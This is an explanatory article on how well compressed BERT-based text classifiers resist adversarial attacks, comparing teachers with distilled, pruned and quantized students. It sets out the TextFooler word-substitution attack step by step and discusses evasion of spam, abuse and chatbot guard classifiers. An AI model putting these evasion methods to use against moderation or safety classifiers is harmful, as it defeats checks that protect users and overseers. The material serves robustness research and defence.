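# Adversarial robustness of compressed text classifiers

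## What is a compressed text classifier, and how is one attacked?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, or abuse or ordinary chat. Many classifiers are neural networks built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. These networks are slow and expensive to run at scale, so developers often shrink them before deployment. The的 result is a compressed text classifier. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps classifying text correctly when someone makes small changes to the text to cause an error, without changing its meaning for a human reader.

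Compression and adversarial attacks both matter in spam and abuse filters. A filter has to process many messages with little computation, which favours a small model, and the people whose messages it blocks have good reason to look for wording that gets through.

### From words to a label

A classifier built on BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In the base version of BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so "film" lies close to "movie". Twelve layers then recalculate the embeddings in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which set how much the numbers for one token depend on the numbers for the others. By the last layer, the embedding for "bank" is different in a text about rivers than in a text about loans.

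The final step reduces all this to one raw score per class. Designs differ in the details: the experiments in *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) averaged the last four layers of a small descendant of BERT and fed the average to a classifying layer. A function named softmax then converts the raw scores z into probabilities:

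pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives it 0.98, and a gap of zero is a tie. To change the label, an attacker has to push the gap past zero. This is awkward in text because words are discrete. Each substitution replaces one embedding with another some distance away, whereas an attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an invisible amount.

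### Why developers want small classifiers

One reason to compress a text classifier is the volume of text it has to process. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform with many young users, reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day and text filters that handle more than 750,000 requests a second. Its filter for personal data handles 370,000 a second at peak. Roblox quadrupled that filter's capacity by moving it to new hardware, separating text preparation from the model's computation, and compressing the model. Roblox (2024) had described its in-house text filter as an extended DistilBERT, the best-known compressed version of BERT, combined with hand-written pattern rules. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) built their toxicity model, which works on characters instead of words, to be compact enough for a public service that has to answer quickly.

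The other reason to compress a classifier is to run it on a phone. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* (March 2025), the company checks text messages for scams on the phone so that conversations stay private. For phone calls, Google ran its Gemini Nano model on the Pixel 9 and smaller models on phones going back to the Pixel 6. By 2026 the message check covered more than 20 countries, but according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the company limits the larger Gemini model to recent flagship phones in three of them.

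The payment app Alipay had tighter limits still. In *Put Teacher in Student's Shoes*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that sent each request to a server and took about a second on average to answer, but the product needed answers within 300 milliseconds. The compressed model also had to fit into 4 megabytes. The company reports that the model now runs on the phone with an average response time of 214 milliseconds, and that the same approach cut cloud computing costs by 40% in another part of the app.

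People also actively try to evade small filters. Roblox says its users keep inventing slang and new ways to get around its moderation tools, and it employs red teams, people who simulate attacks, to look for weaknesses.

### Four routes to a small model

The most direct way to make a classifier small is to use a compact architecture, a network designed with fewer parameters from the start. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, reuses one set of weights in every layer, so a deeper network takes no more storage than a shallow one. It also stores short embeddings and computes longer ones from them. Wang and colleagues note that embeddings take up 44.7% of the parameters in a two-layer ALBERT, so shrinking the vocabulary can make the model much smaller. They found that cutting it to 3,072 tokens reduced accuracy only slightly, while cutting it to 2,048 hurt accuracy badly.

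Pruning removes parts of a trained network by multiplying each weight by a mask value of 1 or 0. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, usually over several rounds. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads or layers, which ordinary hardware can take advantage of more easily. In *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe earlier experiments in which BERT with 40% to 90% of its weights removed could still reach about the accuracy of the full model after retraining.

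Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. In an 8-bit scheme, the developer picks a step size and records each weight as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.337 is stored as 34, which represents 0.34 and takes a quarter of the space of the usual 32-bit number. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. It can lose substantially less accuracy than post-training quantization, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

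Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Sanh, Debut and colleagues made DistilBERT this way in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). They started with every second layer of BERT and trained the student to reproduce BERT's predictions of missing words. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, ran 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Its accuracy on IMDb film reviews was 92.8%, against 93.5% for BERT. On an iPhone 7 Plus, a question-answering version ran 71% faster than its BERT counterpart and took up 207 megabytes. Most of the distillation happened before the model had any particular task. A developer who wants a spam filter can therefore fine-tune DistilBERT on labelled messages without a teacher. Other distilled classifiers, unlike this one, learn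 to copy the decisions of a teacher that already classifies text.

Developers combine these methods freely, but the order matters because each step changes the model that the next one starts from. The Alipay model uses a two-layer ALBERT, a shortened vocabulary, distillation and post-training 8-bit quantization. Together, these shrank a BERT classifier from 407 megabytes to 1.91 and lowered its accuracy on TNEWS, a set of Chinese news headlines, from 57.5% to 54.0%. Everything before quantization made the model about 54 times smaller, and quantization then shrank it by another factor of four while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Ordinary distillation did not help a student that small on this task. The student scored 51.0% with it and 51.9% when trained without a teacher. Wang and colleagues reached 54.9% only with a variant in which the teacher also keeps training and adjusts to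 the student.

### The distillation loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For an ordinary classifier, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that this loss ignores most of what a good model has learned. Their teacher model, a classifier of handwritten digits, might give one "2" a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another "2" the reverse. The ratios between these probabilities contain information about which digits resemble each other that is missing from the true label.

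Probabilities that small have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues divided the raw scores by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 1 nothing changes; higher values flatten the probabilities and bring the small ones into view. In a common modern form the student's loss is

L = (1 − λ) · CE + λ · T² · KL(t ‖ s)

where CE is the student's cross-entropy on the true label at temperature 1, t and s are the softened probabilities of teacher and student, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ tᵢ ln(tᵢ / sᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. For a fixed teacher that differs from the divergence only by a constant, so training proceeds identically.

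The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence roughly steady when a developer tries different temperatures. Without it, the slope of the soft term with respect to a student score would be (sᵢ − tᵢ)/T. At high temperatures, the difference sᵢ − tᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the teacher's influence would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T².

Take an invented review, "The plot is thin but the cast is a delight", with the true label "favourable". Suppose the teacher's raw scores are 4 for favourable and 0 for hostile, the student's are 1 and 0, T is 2 and λ is 0.5. The student gives the true label a probability of 0.731, so CE = −ln 0.731 = 0.313. Halving the scores yields softened probabilities of 0.8808 and 0.1192 for the teacher and 0.6225 and 0.3775 for the student, and

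KL = 0.8808 · ln(0.8808/0.6225) + 0.1192 · ln(0.1192/0.3775) = 0.168

The loss is 0.5 × 0.313 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.168, or about 0.49. The table gives the same calculation for two other students.

| Student's score gap | Cross-entropy | KL at T = 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.168 | 0.493 |
| 4 (same as teacher) | 0.018 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.130 | 0.259 |

Cross-entropy alone would give the lowest loss to the student whose gap is 8, because it is the most confident in the right answer. The soft term penalises that student for being more confident than its teacher. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the teacher's outputs show how uncertain it is about each text, but not which wrong answers most resemble the right one, as they did in the digit example.

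Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on 10,000 handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained on its own and 74 after distillation at a temperature of 20. However, the smaller network had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting when trained on its own, so the comparison overstates the benefit of distillation. They generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's outputs. For a student with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones.

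Many later methods also train the student to match the teacher's internal representations, because final outputs give the student little information about how the teacher computed them. Sanh and colleagues added a loss term that aligns the directions of the two networks' internal vectors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of variants of such feature matching.

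### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a text that causes a classifier to mislabel it when it had labelled the original correctly, even though a human reader would give both versions the same label. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) require that the model's label for the altered text X′ differ from its label for the original X, and that a similarity score between X and X′ stay above a threshold ε. Because the score only approximates human judgement, they also asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time.

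An attacker's method depends on how much access they have to the classifier. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a change in each input number. HotFlip, which *Evasion Attacks* (2026) cites as the method that brought this approach to text, uses gradients to pick the letter or word whose replacement should raise the loss most. A model shipped inside a phone app may be vulnerable to this if the attacker can extract it. An online service usually keeps its weights private but may return probabilities, in which case the attacker can try changes to the text and keep those that lower the probability of the correct label. If the service returns only the label, the attacker can't see whether a change lowered the model's confidence unless the label flips. The attacker then typically has to find heavily altered text that flips the label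 and work back towards the original.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs probabilities but no gradients. It works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text, and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in the probability of the new label.
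2. Sort the words by this score and set aside function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the highest-ranking word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings specially adjusted for synonyms, accepting only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way). Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Insert each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, places the new text too far from the old one. Submit the survivors to the classifier.
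5. If any candidate flips the label, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

If the words run out before the label flips, the attack has failed.

Suppose a classifier rates "The service was slow and the food was bland" as negative with a probability of 0.95. Deleting "bland" lowers the probability to 0.70, deleting "slow" lowers it to 0.81, and deleting any other word hardly changes it, so TextFooler replaces "bland" first. The best replacement, "mild", lowers the probability to 0.64. This isn't enough to change the classification, but TextFooler keeps the word. It then replaces "slow" with "unhurried", which lowers the probability to 0.43, and the classifier now rates the review as positive. These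 numbers are invented, but Jin and colleagues give a similar real example, in which an older type of neural network classified a film review differently after "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully".

The attack cut BERT's accuracy on a set of one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Most of this drop comes from the ranking in the first two steps. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly. The sentence-similarity filter weakens the attack; without it, BERT's accuracy fell to 6.2%.

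### Other attacks

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) also swaps words for synonyms, which it takes from the WordNet dictionary. It ranks the words to replace by combining how much the classifier depends on each word with how much the best synonym for that word lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label.

BERT-Attack finds the vulnerable words in a similar way but uses a second BERT to generate replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. The results tend to be fluent, though a replacement that fits the context may not mean the same thing as the original word.

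Character-level attacks swap, insert or delete characters to misspell the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. A person easily reads "terirble" as "terrible", but a tokenizer splits it into fragments with quite different embeddings. TextBugger combines such misspellings with whole-word replacements.

Any of these can be used as a direct attack, which builds its altered texts against the model under test, or as a transfer attack, which reuses texts built against a different model. Transfer attacks are convenient when the attacker cannot query the target, but they are usually weaker. In a test by Jin and colleagues, BERT correctly classified 87.9% of altered IMDb reviews that had all fooled a recurrent network.

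### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to add altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on reviews that TextFooler had altered and then attacked it again, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. The retrained model still misclassified most of the attacked reviews, partly because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so any set of examples covers only a tiny fraction of them.

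A second form of adversarial training leaves the words alone and alters the embeddings. Training then becomes a contest between a minimum and a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is the embedded text, y its true label, θ the weights of the model f, and δ a shift in the embeddings no larger than ε. The inner step searches for the shift that raises the loss most, usually by taking a few steps up the gradient, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that shift applied. Because embeddings are continuous, this is far quicker than searching through synonyms. However, the shifted embeddings need not correspond to any real word, so how well they protect against actual substitutions has to be tested. One such method, FreeLB, raised the accuracy of an uncompressed BERT under TextFooler from 12.2% to 27.2% on IMDb reviews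 in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

### Measuring the damage

If a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test texts correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. Suppose an attacker then targets those 920 texts and flips 800 of them, leaving 120 correct. After-attack accuracy is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, and the attack success rate is 800 out of 920, or 87%. The 80 texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack count as errors in both accuracy figures but are excluded from the attack success rate.

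The success rate equals the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. In one row of results from Zheng and colleagues, BERT goes from 94.1% to 7.8% under BERT-Attack, and (94.1 − 7.8)/94.1 gives their success rate of 91.7%. Two classifiers with different clean accuracies can therefore have the same after-attack accuracy but different success rates, or the reverse. If a student has a clean accuracy of 80% and an after-attack accuracy of 12%, the attack's success rate is 85%. This is slightly better for the student than the 87% above, although the student gets no more texts right under attack and many fewer without one. Comparing a student with its teacher therefore requires clean accuracy and one of the other two figures.

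Two further numbers measure the attacker's effort. The query count is the average number of times the attack submits a text to the model, and a higher count means the model is harder to break. The share of words changed measures how much the attacker had to edit the text; in the restaurant example, it is two words out of nine, or 22%. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries and changed 16.7% of the words in film reviews that averaged 20 words. IMDb reviews averaged 215 words, which gave the attack more words to try changing, and it needed 1,134 queries but changed only 6.1% of the words.

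### Attacks and encoders in current use

The attacks of 2019 and 2020 are still standard. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack against BERT, its close relative RoBERTa and the text-generating model Flan-T5. Researchers commonly run such attacks through TextAttack, a software library of ready-made versions. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used TextAttack to build GAversary, which starts with a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly recombines the most promising ones. In its best case, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while the older attack BAE cut it to 27.6%. GAversary changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, which makes the two results hard to compare.

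Encoders, the BERT-like networks that turn text into vectors for a classifier, have changed somewhat faster. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests detectors that use ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, to identify machine-written text. It alters characters, words and whole sentences, and sentence-level paraphrasing did the most harm. DistilBERT is still a familiar choice when compute is limited, and new models are still made with its method. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) removes layers from a large Polish encoder and uses distillation to recover the lost performance. One version was reduced to 12 layers first, then to 6.

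## Are distilled classifiers easier to fool than their teachers?

Distilled classifiers are easier to fool than their teachers in most direct tests, but only slightly, because the teachers are easy to fool too. The best evidence comes from three 2021 studies that used TextFooler to attack both BERT and students distilled from it. Later researchers have also attacked DistilBERT, but they have seldom tested BERT alongside it.

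### BERT and two of its students

In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and distilled it into two students. One, PKD (patient knowledge distillation), has 67 million parameters and was trained to match some of the teacher's internal layers as well as its outputs. The other, AdaBERT, has 6.4 million parameters and is built from convolutions, which process short runs of neighbouring words. An automated search chose the arrangement of these convolutions for accuracy and speed.

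Guo and colleagues then attacked each model directly with TextFooler. They repeated the comparison between BERT and PKD on AG News, a set of news items in four topics. The attack success rates in this table can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 92.3% | 12.4% | 86.6% | 19.3% | 169 |
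| SST-2, AdaBERT | 89.0% | 7.1% | 92.0% | 14.0% | 113 |
| SST-2, PKD | 90.7% | 6.2% | 93.2% | 14.7% | 121 |
| AG News, BERT | 95.0% | 27.0% | 71.6% | – | – |
| AG News, PKD | 94.8% | 18.7% | 80.3% | – | – |

Out of 1,000 film reviews, BERT would still classify 124 correctly under attack, and PKD 62. PKD's accuracy is half of BERT's, but the gap is only about six percentage points, and both models get more than 85% of the reviews wrong. The gap in percentage points is more useful than the ratio to someone choosing a filter, since neither model would be safe to rely on against this attack.

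The AG News result is harder to dismiss because PKD's accuracy is within 0.2 points of BERT's on ordinary news items but 8.3 points lower under attack. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have considered the student an equal substitute. TextFooler's success rate, the share of initially correct answers it overturns, is also higher against the students than against BERT, so the students don't do worse under attack merely because they start with more errors.

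The effort figures also suggest that the students are easier to fool, and they have the advantage of not being close to zero. In a 20-word review, TextFooler had to change about four words to fool BERT and about three to fool either student. It also needed 28% fewer queries for PKD and 33% fewer for AdaBERT than for BERT.

AdaBERT is about a tenth the size of PKD but did slightly better under attack, so this comparison gives no sign that the smaller student is easier to fool. The 0.9-point difference may be noise, because Guo and colleagues report a single figure for each model, with no spread across repeated training runs.

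### Texts built against another model

Guo and colleagues also tried transfer attacks on SST-2. They altered texts with TextFooler, kept only those that fooled the model it was attacking, and gave them to the students.

| Texts built against | Accuracy of AdaBERT | Accuracy of PKD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53.7% | 56.4% |
| AdaBERT | 0% | 61.0% |
| PKD | 56.5% | 0% |

The zeros appear because every text in those cells had already fooled the model being tested. The other figures are far above the students' accuracy under direct attack, but texts that fooled one model still lower another's accuracy a lot. With only two classes, random guessing would get 50%.

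For both students, texts built against BERT did somewhat more damage than texts built against the other student. This may mean that a student inherits some of its teacher's weak spots. A simpler explanation is that the texts that fool BERT contain more changed words, so they might mislead any classifier more often. Guo and colleagues didn't test texts built against the students on BERT, so we can't tell from their results whether students are more vulnerable than teachers to texts built against another model.

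### Six ways to halve BERT

A difference in robustness between a large teacher and a small student could come from distillation or simply from the smaller size. Separating the two requires several models of the same small size that were trained differently. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares six such models, each with six layers, with the standard twelve-layer BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The comparison also includes pruned and quantized versions of BERT that keep all twelve layers.

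The six-layer models were these:

- The truncated model consists of the teacher's first six layers, fine-tuned on the true labels with no further help from the teacher.
- The pure distillation model starts from the same six layers but learns only to match the teacher's probabilities.
- PKD starts there too, and matches internal layers as well.
- DistilBERT and TinyBERT are ready-made students that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI. TinyBERT's distillation matches the teacher layer by layer.
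- BERT-of-Theseus also starts from the teacher's first six layers. Its training gradually swaps the teacher's layers for smaller substitutes, and it uses the true labels without any loss term for imitating the teacher's probabilities.

Xu and colleagues wanted to know how closely each compressed model behaved like the original, since a company that tests one model and deploys another would like the two to agree even in their mistakes. They therefore defined two measures of what they call loyalty. Label loyalty is the share of texts on which student and teacher choose the same label, whether or not it is correct. Probability loyalty compares their full outputs:

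probability loyalty = 1 − √JS(P, Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far P and Q are from their average. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is never infinite and gives the same value whichever model comes first.

Suppose that a teacher gives one label a probability of 0.95 and a student gives it 0.65. They agree on the label, so label loyalty is perfect for that text. The average M is 0.80 and 0.20, JS is 0.077 with natural logarithms, and the probability loyalty is 0.72. A system that acts only on confident predictions might act on the teacher's output but not on the student's.

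The table lists results for the small models, from most to least robust. The success rates are approximate because Xu and colleagues took the clean accuracies from an outside test server.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Probability loyalty | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 12 layers | 84.5% | 100 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 89.6 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 81.8% | 82.5 | 8.3% | 89.9% | 89.7 |
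| TinyBERT | 82.7% | 88.4 | 6.7% | 91.9% | 82.1 |
| PKD | 81.3% | 89.0 | 6.4% | 92.1% | 81.9 |
| Pure distillation | 81.1% | 89.5 | 6.2% | 92.4% | 80.1 |
| DistilBERT | 82.4% | 88.4 | 5.9% | 92.8% | 80.8 |
| Truncated and fine-tuned | 81.1% | 84.9 | 4.4% | 94.6% | 78.0 |

In this test, all four distilled students were easier to fool than their teacher but harder to fool than the truncated model, which was trained without a teacher. The truncated model and the purely distilled student have the same architecture, starting weights and clean accuracy, so they give the clearest comparison. Cutting the network in half and fine-tuning it lowered after-attack accuracy from 8.1% to 4.4%. Training the same half with the teacher's probabilities gave 6.2%, recovering about half the loss, so it is misleading to say that distillation makes a classifier fragile.

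BERT-of-Theseus has half as many layers as the teacher and 2.7 points less clean accuracy, but it matches the teacher in both after-attack accuracy and the number of queries the attack needed. So, at least on this task, halving a network's layers doesn't necessarily make it easier to fool. BERT-of-Theseus also has the lowest probability loyalty of the six, while the most loyal model, pure distillation, is less robust. Evidently, a model that imitates the teacher more closely on ordinary text isn't always better at resisting attack.

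The distillation loss doesn't seem to be what makes the other students less robust, either. When Xu and colleagues added it to the Theseus method, probability loyalty rose from 82.5 to 91.4 and clean accuracy rose to 82.6%, while after-attack accuracy barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.0%. All of this evidence comes from one task. Their smaller set of results on SST-2 doesn't include BERT-of-Theseus.

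### How much can gaps this small tell us?

The MNLI gaps are unlikely to be accidents of training, because Xu and colleagues ran each test three times and the after-attack figures varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. It is less certain that the gaps carry over to other data. On SST-2, the same researchers found almost no difference between the teacher and a six-layer distilled model. After-attack accuracy was 7.5% for the teacher and 7.2% for the distilled model, with 81 and 80 queries and attack success rates of 91.8% and 92.1%. On the same data set, however, Guo and colleagues found that PKD kept only half as many correct answers as BERT.

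The teacher, an undefended BERT, scored 12.4% under TextFooler in one study and 7.5% in the other. Wang and Lin (2025) attacked the whole test set instead of a sample and got 6.6% in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. These three scores for nominally the same model differ by almost as much as the largest gap between teacher and student on that data set. Attack settings, fine-tuning and the choice of test texts all affect the score, so a student from one study can't be compared with a teacher from another.

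Wang and Lin's benchmark helps explain why the gaps between teachers and students look so small, although it contains no distilled models. They attacked BERT and two stronger encoders of similar design, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Under TextFooler the three scored 6.6%, 7.8% and 8.6%, a spread of two points. Under TextBugger they scored 28.1%, 31.5% and almost 40%, a spread of nearly twelve. When an attack succeeds on almost every text, models have little room to differ, so a somewhat weaker attack might well show a wider gap. The AG News result is consistent with this. BERT still classified 27.0% of those texts correctly under attack, and PKD trailed it by 8.3 points, compared with 6.2 on SST-2.

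### One shared set of altered texts

A second drawback of comparing models by direct attack is that each model is tested on different texts. Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *How to Select One Among All?*, tried to avoid this by building a shared test set. They ran TextFooler against six models, allowing it to replace at most 15% of the words, and discarded altered texts that the attacked model represented as either nearly identical to the original or very far from it. They then pooled the best of the remaining texts and tested all six models on the pool. This mixes the two kinds of attack, since each model is tested on some texts built against itself and many more built against the others.

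Across seven language tasks, BERT averaged 80.2 on the pool and a fine-tuned DistilBERT averaged 75.9. Two students of the same size as DistilBERT, which had also learned each task from BERT, scored between them. ALP-KD, which matches internal layers, averaged 77.0, and Annealing-KD, which starts with heavily softened teacher outputs and gradually sharpens them, averaged 78.4. In a larger pair, RoBERTa-large scored 70.7 and its distilled version 65.8. This ranking agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that learning the task from a teacher helps, but the student usually still does worse than the teacher.

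Li and colleagues concluded that the gap between teacher and student is larger on altered text than on ordinary text, but their figures support this only weakly. Across the same seven tasks, BERT leads DistilBERT by an average of 3.7 points on ordinary text and 4.2 on altered text. The increase comes entirely from CoLA, a task in which the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA is poorly suited to TextFooler because swapping a word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so that the original label is wrong. Without CoLA, the gap is 3.0 points on ordinary text and 2.5 on altered text. For RoBERTa-large and its distilled version, the gap is almost 7 points on ordinary text and 4.9 on altered text.

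The pool was also mostly easy for BERT, which classified 89.8% of the altered MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 84.6% of the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues mostly showed that DistilBERT is a less accurate classifier than BERT. Their experiment provides little evidence about whether DistilBERT is also easier to fool.

### DistilBERT among other encoders

Several later studies test DistilBERT alongside other encoders, though they don't focus on the gap between teacher and student. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) reports attacks on five models that classify film reviews. BERT-Attack fooled both BERT and DistilBERT on 100% of the texts, and an attack that introduces typing errors fooled both on 50%. A third attack, limited to replacements from a fixed list, fooled BERT on 40% and DistilBERT on 30%. The fixed-list attack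 fooled ALBERT, the other compact model, on only 10% of the texts, but the typing-error attack fooled it on 80%.

These rates are less informative than they look. Vitorino and colleagues don't state how many texts they attacked, but every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests a very small sample. If they attacked only ten texts, the difference between 40% and 30% is a single review.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares DistilBERT with DeBERTa on Yelp reviews. With four of the methods it tested for choosing which words to change, the attack succeeded against DistilBERT 97% to 98% of the time, using 329 to 448 queries, and against DeBERTa 95% to 98% of the time, using 462 to 469. DeBERTa isn't DistilBERT's teacher, and the two differ in design and training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

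Even so, the attack needed fewer queries for the distilled model than for the larger one in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, of Xu and colleagues, and in this one. Vitorino and colleagues found the same with BERT-Attack, which needed an average of 105 queries for DistilBERT and 135 for BERT. When an attack succeeds almost every time, the number of queries it needs is a better guide to which model is weaker than its success rate. By that measure, distilled models are consistently somewhat easier to fool, although the margin ranges from about 1% on Xu and colleagues' SST-2 test to a third for AdaBERT.

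As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same attack on a current encoder, such as ModernBERT, and on a student distilled from it. *Evasion Attacks*, from that month, still uses DistilBERT, and it measures how a prepared list of surface edits shifts the classifier's confidence rather than running a full attack.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, offers a reason for the shortage. Papers on distillation typically report how much of the teacher's main score the student has kept, and leave robustness to specialists. Wang objects that a student can match its teacher on one measurement and still differ from it by any amount on another. The AG News students in Guo and colleagues' study illustrate this. Wang proposes that every paper on distillation include a short statement of which abilities matter for the student's intended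 use, how they were tested, and what the student lost. Wang's example of research that did measure such losses concerns models of program code, not ordinary text.

### Safety classifiers distilled from language models

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, called a guard model, to check whether a request or an answer breaks their rules. The open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, so distilling them would be useful. As teachers, they are tens of times larger than BERT.

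da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, sort about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm. They trained a range of small students on the result, from simple word-based classifiers to encoders and small text-generating models. The encoder takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor. They then tested teacher and students on 6,361 texts whose labels came from elsewhere.

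The students did about as well as the teacher on the adversarial part of this test, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the teacher did better on the plainly worded part. The smallest text-generating student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher, a difference of about six prompts in a set of 600.

This is encouraging, but overlapping intervals mean only that the test found no clear difference, not that there is none. More importantly, the adversarial prompts came from public collections and hadn't been altered to defeat these particular students. Results on a fixed collection like this, called a challenge set, are weak evidence of how a model would handle a direct attack. PKD correctly classified more than half of the texts built against BERT in Guo and colleagues' transfer test, but only 6.2% of the reviews when TextFooler attacked it directly.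 Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also didn't design their classifier to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's restrictions. As of October 2026, no published work appears to report the after-attack accuracy of a distilled safety classifier alongside that of its teacher.

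## Do pruning and quantization weaken a classifier or strengthen it?

Pruning and quantization can either weaken or strengthen a classifier, and what developers do after compression seems to matter more than the compression itself. In tests on BERT, quantizing the weights of a trained classifier made it much harder to fool, and removing attention heads helped a little, but retraining the compressed model cancelled both gains. Models of program code mostly became easier to fool when researchers pruned or quantized them. Some researchers have chosen which weights to prune by training against attacks, and their pruned classifiers resist the TextFooler attack far better than BERT does.

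### Rounding, pruning and retraining BERT

Xu and colleagues compressed their twelve-layer versions of BERT by storing the weights in 8 bits or removing 45% of the attention heads, then trained some of the compressed models further. The table shows results on MNLI under the TextFooler attack. The original BERT was the teacher for the distilled versions.

| Version of BERT | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Queries |
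|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 |
| Post-training quantization | 80.7% | 40.2% | 91.6 |
| Post-training quantization, then fine-tuned | 82.9% | 7.1% | 84.5 |
| Post-training quantization, then distilled | 84.1% | 7.5% | 86.1 |
| Quantization-aware training | 83.4% | 6.8% | 82.7 |
| Head pruning | 80.9% | 9.1% | 90.5 |
| Head pruning, then fine-tuned | 83.2% | 7.2% | 83.2 |
| Head pruning, then distilled | 84.2% | 8.3% | 90.5 |
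| Head pruning, distilled, then quantized | 80.8% | 38.4% | 90.9 |

Post-training quantization cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 50%. Out of 1,000 sentence pairs, the quantized model classified 402 correctly under attack, compared with 81 for the original. Without an attack, it classified 38 fewer correctly than the original. On SST-2, accuracy under attack rose less, from 7.5% to 26.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Head pruning raised accuracy under attack by one point on MNLI and 0.6 points on SST-2, which would hardly matter to anyone running a filter.

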